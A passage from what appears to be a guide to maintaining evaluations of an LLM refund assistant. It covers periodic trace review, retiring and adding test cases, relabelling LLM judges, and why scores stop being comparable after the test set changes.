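Given the results above, model B would reach the last step. Two weeks on a tenth of the traffic is about 500 requests, which is enough to catch a serious fault but far too few to measure a small change in how often customers write again.

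### Upkeep

The rule goes out of date as the product and its customers change. The hamel.dev guide recommends reading at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, and after product changes or surges in complaints. Between these reviews, someone should read 10 to 20 traces a week, focusing on unusual ones such as very long conversations. Each batch should still include some random traces. A mature product may need the full review only once a month. Confirmed failures become new test cases.

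Teams should remove tests from the suite as well as add them. A test that every version passes provides little information, and teams should remove an expensive one sooner than a cheap one. The guide suggests first trying to make the test harder. The decision also depends on how serious the failure would be. The refund team can run its date check on every change because it costs almost nothing, and it should keep running a judge that looks for disclosed addresses before each release, even if the judge hasn't found one in a year. It can drop a judge with the same record that only checks a minor formatting detail.

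Each LLM judge needs fresh human labels whenever its model or prompt, the returns policy or the assistant's model changes. Between these changes, the manager can label some of the weekly traces before seeing the judge's verdicts. If 15% of replies fail, 20 traces a week will give her only about a dozen bad replies a month, so she will again need to look for more where failures are likely.

After this maintenance, new scores can't be compared with old ones. Suppose model A passes 92 of 100 test cases. The team retires 40 that it always passes and adds 20 based on recent failures, and model A passes 8 of those. Its new score is 60 out of 80, or 75%, although its responses haven't changed. If model B then scores 80% on the new set, it is 5 points ahead of model A, even though 80% is lower than model A's old 92%.

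To compare models A and B, the team has to run both on the same test set. The comparison still favours model B if the new cases came from model A's failures, just as it would if the criteria came only from those failures. The team should therefore record where each case came from and compare the models on randomly drawn requests. For tracking quality over years, the guide recommends product metrics such as customer retention, which don't change when somebody edits the test set.
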